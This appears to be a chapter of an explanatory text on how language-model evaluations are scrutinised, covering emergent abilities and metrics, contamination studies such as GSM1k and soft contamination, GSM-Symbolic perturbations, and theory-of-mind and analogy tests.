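In the first of the paper's three tests, four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped as model size increased when the answers were four or five digits long. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and found that performance improved steadily with model size.

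They also generated more test questions and found that every model beat chance even under exact match. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is the paper's best evidence, because the formula predicted this pattern as well as the disappearance of the jump, but it covers only two tasks and one model family.

The second test surveyed BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 metrics. To find jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the overall change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed any jumps. Exact match and the ordinary multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics.

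The formula also explains exact match much better than it explains multiple choice. The score on a single multiple-choice question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable, but a benchmark averages many questions. If they flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. A jump in the average means that many questions flipped at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

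For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used a different metric, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options. When they applied it to tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. As networks trained to compress and rebuild small photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly. But when the researchers counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild photographs appeared abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave a point only for classifying a whole group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring created the jumps in language models, just as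 the makeup survey didn't show which cues the face classifier had used.

Schaeffer and colleagues added that some jumps could be due to chance, because people could examine so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but the figures they list (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to produce a few jumps by chance.

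The paper says that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but also that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models can't have them. Koyejo went further than the paper on predictability in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), calling the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". The paper had shown after the fact that the curves were smooth, but it hadn't forecast a large model's score from smaller ones.

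### Sometimes only the right answer will do

Wei answered in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that softer metrics make some jumps disappear, but argued that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help test whether a model can add. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact-match scores, but it doesn't rebut the finding that the models were getting closer to the right answer all along.

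His reply about prediction was stronger. He wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let people predict a large model's exact-match score from small models, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half as much. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

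Wei also gave counterexamples. On a task that required converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the cross-entropy loss had a large kink. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. So changing the metric removes only some of the jumps.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but treated p^L as a reason to expect jumps in useful performance, because many real tasks, particularly ones that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to go right. His 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete gets close to a metre. The same compounding of errors across steps makes models fail on puzzles with long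 solutions.

Barak also pointed out that people often can't divide a task into steps until they have solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues could measure progress on addition because everyone knows the answer consists of digits. A researcher who wants to know when a model will solve an open scientific problem may not know its parts, and so has no p to track. Barak argued that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve.

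### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence that emergent abilities are not purely a scoring artifact in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They then plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it learns from, rather than model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, whether they were small models trained for a long time or larger ones trained more briefly.

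On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four benchmarks were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two sets of exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which changes continuously, and still found the threshold.

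Scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The continuous check covered only the exams, not the mathematics problems, where exact match requires several steps to go right. A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning line, because losses depend on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Still, the exams are multiple-choice tests, which p^L explains poorly, and their scores showed the flat stretch under both metrics.

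Du and colleagues also found that the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps, can improve while a model is still only guessing. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75. Lower is better, so moving from the first kind of guessing to the second halves the score, although the model is no better at identifying the right answer. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could be of this kind, so the sceptics' rescoring of multiple-choice tests is much less convincing than their rescoring of sums.

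The three sceptics later narrowed the claim in a second paper, written with others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed scores on multiple-choice questions through each stage of their calculation. The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of this probability correlated strongly with training computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

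Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model is right, but if one of them gets the whole 0.6, it is wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. These changes don't cancel out across questions, and switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability. In 2023 the original three researchers had written that continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes", but their own later work contradicts the word "predictable" for multiple-choice tests.

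### Real jumps in single models, smooth changes in the odds

Nearly all the graphs in this dispute show one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers trained the same model many times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

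The researchers trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A graph with one run per size could therefore show a jump only because one run landed in the lower group and the run at the next size landed in the upper. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

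In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They reset its top layer 80 times and retrained it on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A continuous measure again showed two groups. The groups differed mostly in answer format, so the result is weak evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see whether the pattern holds.

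The result is a problem for both sides. A given model may really have or lack a skill, as Wei and colleagues thought, and changing the metric won't remove that difference. But the chance that training produces the skill may simply rise with model size, without any particular size at which the skill appears.

### Forecasting an ability that small models don't show

Since 2025 researchers have worked more on prediction, the part of the original claim that rescoring did not refute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, results were noisy, had no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. Small differences in set-up also affected the results. One common-sense test had a clean trend in one study but an up-and-down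 pattern in another that used a different number of answer options.

Their standard was strict, since they counted a task as predictable only if it fitted a straight line after a simple transformation. Apple researchers were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a curve to 12 benchmarks in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training computation C:

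−log(accuracy) = A / C^α.

Here A and α are positive numbers that differ between benchmarks. The logarithm of the exact-match formula from 2023 has the same form, with parameters in place of computation. The Apple group predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used for the fit, and missed by about two percentage points on average. But they left out any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such results were too noisy. This excludes the flat stretch of near-chance scores where an emergent ability would not yet show.

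van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, took on the flat stretch directly. Two of the researchers, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had also worked on the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities. Their method makes a hard test easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model the first 10%, 20% or 30% of a worked solution. Small models that score zero on the original test start to get answers right with enough help, and their scores rise smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, the method fits one curve to all the results:

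accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of computation or model size, H is the amount of help, the β values are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers put in its C and set H to zero.

In one case they used only the two smallest models of a family to forecast a much larger one's score on a mathematics competition. The true score was 12%. The standard method predicted close to 100%, while the forecast using hints was off by three points. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In another experiment, they used a stronger model to steer weaker ones towards the answer. They forecast the target model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points, using models trained with at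 most a thousandth of its computation.

This comes close to what Wei had asked for, a smooth measurement on small models that predicts a sharp score on a large one. But the large models already existed, so the forecasts were retrospective. The method needs a verified solution to every problem, and the group tested it on questions answered in a single reply, not on long tasks where a model uses tools. Random variation between training runs also affected the error. In the steering experiment, the average error was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes and 10.2 points with one, which is consistent with the role of luck that Zhao and colleagues described.

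Two other results show the limits of such forecasts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. Trying only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size revealed no reliable trend in the loss, but trying 256 revealed an accurate one, so a missing trend can be an artifact of badly tuned small models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of computation. Limits fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the limit kept rising, so a forecast based on computation alone would have underestimated the later models.

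*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Lourie, Cho and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that a careful choice of metric can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it, so metrics do not explain everything. Unpredictability now looks more like a limitation of the available methods than a fixed property of the abilities, at least for tests with known solutions.

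### Smooth warnings of sudden harm

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that risks might emerge in the same way as abilities, and for many risks the all-or-nothing metric is the one that matters. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 30 steps, all of which have to work. A model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in about 4% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 74%. Rescoring the attempts by the share of completed steps would give a smooth curve, but the rate of successful attacks would still jump.

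Small tests are especially likely to mislead here. A test with no successes in 100 attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only true success rates above about 3%. A lower rate may still be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. At 0.1% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts against the same target are not independent, so the true chance could be much lower, but a small test with no successes is still poor evidence of safety.

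Longer tests can be very expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, the 3,000 attempts needed for a good chance of detecting a 0.1% success rate would cost $9 million to $15 million. Partial credit and hints are a cheaper way to find out whether a model is getting close to success. The group suggests replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but hasn't tried this on safety evaluations.

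Partial credit can mislead in the other direction if one step is much harder than the rest. A model that always completes 29 of the 30 steps and never completes the last has a step score of 97% and no successful attacks. Evaluators therefore need to report results for each step as well as the average, and to test the hard steps separately, with the earlier steps already completed. If the model begins to get past the hardest step even occasionally, they have a warning that neither the average nor the count of completed attacks would have given them.

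## Writing new questions and altering old ones: memorisation and reasoning

Rescoring leaves the questions unchanged, so it can't show whether a model was trained on them. Popular benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text. If test questions or close variants get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI gave contamination as one reason for retiring the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2026.

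A sceptic can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores as well on these, it didn't need to have memorised the original answers. The sceptic can also change a name, a number or a sentence in known questions to see whether the model's method still works. This test is more specific because each altered question can be compared with its original. But a change that looks trivial can make a question harder or less clear, and a lower score is then weak evidence of memorisation.

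### What a small gap can hide

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the old questions, and solves any other question with probability s. Then

old score = m + (1 − m) × s, and new score = s,

which gives

m = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score).

A model that scores 55% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones would have memorised 10% of the old answers. If the same model could solve 95% of the new questions, memorising 10% of the old answers would add only half a point. Memorisation adds little to a strong model's score, so a small gap doesn't show that its training data were clean. These calculations assume that the two sets are equally hard and that the memorised questions are typical of the rest.

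### A thousand new sums

OpenAI published the roughly 8,500 school-level problems of GSM8K in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a fresh equivalent called GSM1k, built at the data company Scale AI for about $180,000. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale threw out any where the two answers differed. That step and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Since large numbers are harder for models, the researchers dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

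The researchers checked in several ways that the new problems matched those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones in the same time, so the new set may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested models trained before GSM8K existed and found little difference between the sets, but this check was weak because it included models such as the largest version of GPT-2, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

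| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test. In a two-tailed test at the usual 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on the new problems and two did significantly better.

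Even the models with the largest drops solved many problems they could not have seen. Phi-2 got just over half of the new problems right, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size. The formula above suggests that Phi-2 had memorised about 13% of the old answers. It is fair to conclude from these results that benchmark scores were somewhat inflated, but not that the models only memorise.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the scores of the leading 2024 models barely dropped. Developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the test made no difference. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. The formula supports this explanation,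 giving a memorised share of about 3% for GPT-4o, but sampling error in the two scores would allow a share of about 30%. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o could solve the problems, but gives very little evidence about what was in its training data.

Memorisation of the exact test questions doesn't fully explain the drops in the other models either. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of whether the model had been trained on it. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36 (the abstract labels the same figure r²). Llemma, a family of mathematics models, assigned the text a very high probability and had a few GSM8K examples in its training data, but its score hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a relatively low probability and had one of the largest drops. It was trained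 on machine-made examples of good solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's typical reasoning without including the test questions.

These scores date from spring and summer 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Scale kept the questions private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025. Once they are public, contamination can affect GSM1k like any other benchmark.

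### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. These searches miss training examples that pose the same problem in different words, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call soft contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they looked for such examples in the published training data of Olmo 3, searching 1% of its general training text and all the data from its later training stages. A program shortlisted the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were real duplicates.

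They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The filters that AI developers describe in their own reports removed few of these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% for Codeforces and under 1% for MBPP.

The claim about "every problem" depends heavily on the judge. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, it would flag at least one of a hundred non-duplicates more than 99% of the time. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, and the combined error rate must be much lower for Codeforces, because about a quarter of its problems had no match at all. For MBPP, it is more informative that about 40% of the closest passages counted as duplicates, far more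 than the judge's errors could produce.

The group also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the other half too, which the model had not seen in any form, but stayed near 28% on a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. The comparison is weak, since 28% is close to guessing on those puzzles and a modest improvement might not have shown. Training on reworded logic puzzles didn't help, while training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on a separate coding test from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real gain in skill.

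The group then tried what they considered a realistic dose, four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples. Scores on unseen MuSR questions were 10 to 11 points higher than those of models trained on clean data. But the group had estimated that dose from MBPP and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Because they duplicated 125 questions, one training example in twenty was a near-copy of a MuSR question. The experiment shows that soft contamination can inflate scores substantially, but the 10 points shouldn't be read as an estimate for commercial models.

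GSM1k would not reveal this kind of inflation because it resembles GSM8K so closely. A model trained on thousands of problems in GSM8K's style would do well on both. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the gain is probably shallow.

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers. If the model has already seen the test, this training may only make it better at retrieving answers it has stored. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how such training can activate memorisation shortcuts. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning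 data, for example, contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which its developers had reported a score. They have since fixed the error. Anyone can check a suspicious gain by taking problems written after the model's data were collected and testing the model on them before and after the extra training. Detection tools are less dependable, as *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues for models that write out long workings before they answer.

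### The same problem with different numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, altered old questions instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They argued that a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the numbers are. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem contains a remark irrelevant to the answer.

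| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on questions with new names and numbers, though the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one cause, and proposed that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

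In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the new questions were harder. The Apple paper prints only one template in full. Its original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in addition, and estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama 3 8B the gap was under one point.

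Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that modern models are good at sums of this size. When they checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's own answers, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. But if an answer takes four calculations and the errors are independent, all four would be right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the altered questions. Arithmetic could then account for about two points of Gemma's eight-point drop, or roughly a quarter.

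The second disagreement was about statistics. The Apple group compared the average over 50 versions with the score on the original 100 questions, and treated the original score as exact. The average is precise to within about half a point, so even a small gap looks significant. But the original score comes from only one set of numbers, so luck affects it too. A simple alternative is to treat the original questions as a 51st version. Gemma 2 9B's original score is then about 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which is hard to attribute to luck. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's is close to its average.

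Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it again when only the names change, and Gemma 2 9B doesn't always do so. This is their best evidence of fragility, because changing the names doesn't change the arithmetic. But it is poor evidence of memorised answers, because the answer stays the same and a model that recalled it could still give it.

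Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the original 25 models, all small enough to download. After allowing for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant change in performance in only 8 of the 20. They also confirmed that the altered questions contain larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. When they asked the models to write a short program instead of doing the sums, large numbers no longer made a significant difference.

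The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. Phi-2 was bad at arithmetic. Gemma 2B improved when the prompt told it to list the known quantities first, so it may have been losing track of them. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The non-significant results don't rule out small drops, because 100 templates are too few to do so. But only a handful of small models now support the original paper's general conclusion about language models.

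All 25 models in the original paper answered the same altered questions, so one batch of awkward numbers would have lowered all their scores. This makes it less telling that 22 of them scored lower on these questions than on the originals. The table of results may also contain copying mistakes. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on the altered questions, though they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

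### Small kiwis and cheap muffins

The irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions like this.

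*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the original paper's drops to the questions. Apple didn't release this part of its data, so the post used new remarks in the same style, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same drops as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be truly irrelevant. On those 117, no model lost more than about two points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

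GPT-4o's recovery is the most informative result. The post used the version that was current when Apple wrote its paper, so progress since 2024 can't explain why the model did well on the filtered questions. Either it had been reacting to real ambiguity in the original questions, or the filter had removed the ones that were hard for it.

The second possibility deserves more attention than the post gives it. A language model decided which remarks were clear, so the filter may have kept mainly those that language models easily ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the remarks and a second auditor kept 36%, and the two agreed only slightly more than chance (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drops disappeared under either auditor, which is somewhat reassuring, but both were language models, and a panel of people would have been a better judge.

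Apple's published examples include both kinds of question. One asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but a careful person might think the donation was meant to count. In another, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices, which is wrong. The kiwi question is somewhere in between, because small kiwis still count as kiwis, but people rarely mention a detail in a maths problem for no reason.

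One of Apple's own experiments suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole drop. The researchers gave models eight worked examples in which the right answer ignored an irrelevant remark, which should have made the convention obvious. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These were small models, and nobody has reported whether the same examples would have helped GPT-4o. Until Apple releases the questions, we can't say how much of the 2024 drop came from bad questions. The claim that leading models can't ignore an irrelevant remark now has little support, since early-2026 models ignored clearly irrelevant remarks with almost no loss of accuracy.

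### The label on a transparent bag

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people think. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, who also co-wrote the study of dating photographs, reported that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged by itself in language models.

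One of Kosinski's stories describes a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but can't see inside. To test whether the model had followed the facts, Kosinski had it finish a sentence about what Sam finds when she opens the bag, and it gave popcorn a probability of 100%. He then had it complete "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave chocolate 99%. Both answers are right, because the bag contains popcorn but Sam has only the label to go on.

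Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that the bag is transparent and Sam can see the popcorn inside. She still reads the "chocolate" label. Anyone who follows the story would expect her to believe the bag contains popcorn, but the model gave chocolate a probability of 95% and popcorn 0%. Ullman also tried other changes that should have kept the label from misleading her.

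| Version of the story | Sam believes it is popcorn | Sam believes it is chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Sam can't see inside | 0% | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 0% | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 2% | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% | 87% |

In a similar story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself.

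The failures may be less damning than they look, because the model's answers depended on the wording of the prompt as well as on the story. After the transparent-bag story, Ullman also had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. This time it correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure on this prompt, which he traced to an extra space that made chocolate the likelier answer.

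Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should count for more than many successes. If a machine can do 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, nobody would average its results and conclude that it has learned to multiply. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability, but it doesn't identify which part of the ability was missing. To find out, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

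That is only a partial defence. Ullman's story states that the contents are visible, so the model didn't need to know anything about plastic. It had to work out that Sam, who is looking at the bag, now knows what it contains. False-belief tasks are in large part meant to test the ability to work out what someone knows from what they can see.

The 2024 version of Kosinski's study addressed the concern about memorisation more directly. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. GPT-4 was thus compared to younger children than GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had been in 2023. The same review cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false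 beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

Ullman's percentages describe a GPT-3.5 model from early 2023, and he expected later models to pass his variations. He also argued that passing wouldn't settle whether they have a theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examine how language models now solve false-belief tasks. Working mainly with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond when the representation is an outdated photograph rather than anyone's belief.

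This finding fits neither side of the 2023 dispute well. A mechanism that also works for photographs is more general than a memorised story about Sam and her popcorn. It also isn't specialised for reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string puzzles test whether someone can spot a rule and apply it elsewhere. If *abc* becomes *abd*, then *ijk* should become *ijl*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on a range of analogy problems, without training the model on them. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and early tests suggested that GPT-4 did even better.

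Two commentaries, one of them by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, challenged this with puzzles in made-up alphabets. If the alphabet begins *m, t, q, x, b* and *mtq* becomes *mtx*, then *tqx* should become *tqb*. The rule is the same as before, but a model can't rely on having seen the ordinary alphabet many times in its training data. The critics used such puzzles to present evidence that GPT models' skill with analogies was less general than it had seemed.

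Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve puzzles in the new alphabets.

The altered puzzles require counting as well as analogy. In the ordinary alphabet, most people and models can name the letter after *k* without working it out. In a shuffled one, the solver has to find each letter in a list and count along from it, and a rule that moves a letter by two places requires more counting. A model may identify the rule and then miscount. If it can write and run a short program to look up the positions, miscounting is no longer a problem, and a wrong answer is better evidence that it missed the rule.

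Whether that is a fair test depends on the claim. If the claim is about recognising analogies, removing the counting eliminates a confound, much as asking for a program removed the arithmetic from the altered GSM8K problems. But the program does part of the task, so the test can't show that the network can do all of it unaided. People also find unfamiliar alphabets harder, so it is useful to compare how much a model's score and theirs fall when both get the same puzzles and tools.

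## Checking the answers and the grader: exams, coding tests and mathematics

New questions don't help much if the marking is wrong. Most benchmarks are too large for people to mark, so a program compares answers with a key, runs tests on a model's code or uses another language model to judge the answers. A sceptic can read the raw answers and solve a sample of the tasks without looking at the key. The sceptic can also give the grader work already known to be right or wrong, to see whether it passes wrong answers or fails correct ones.

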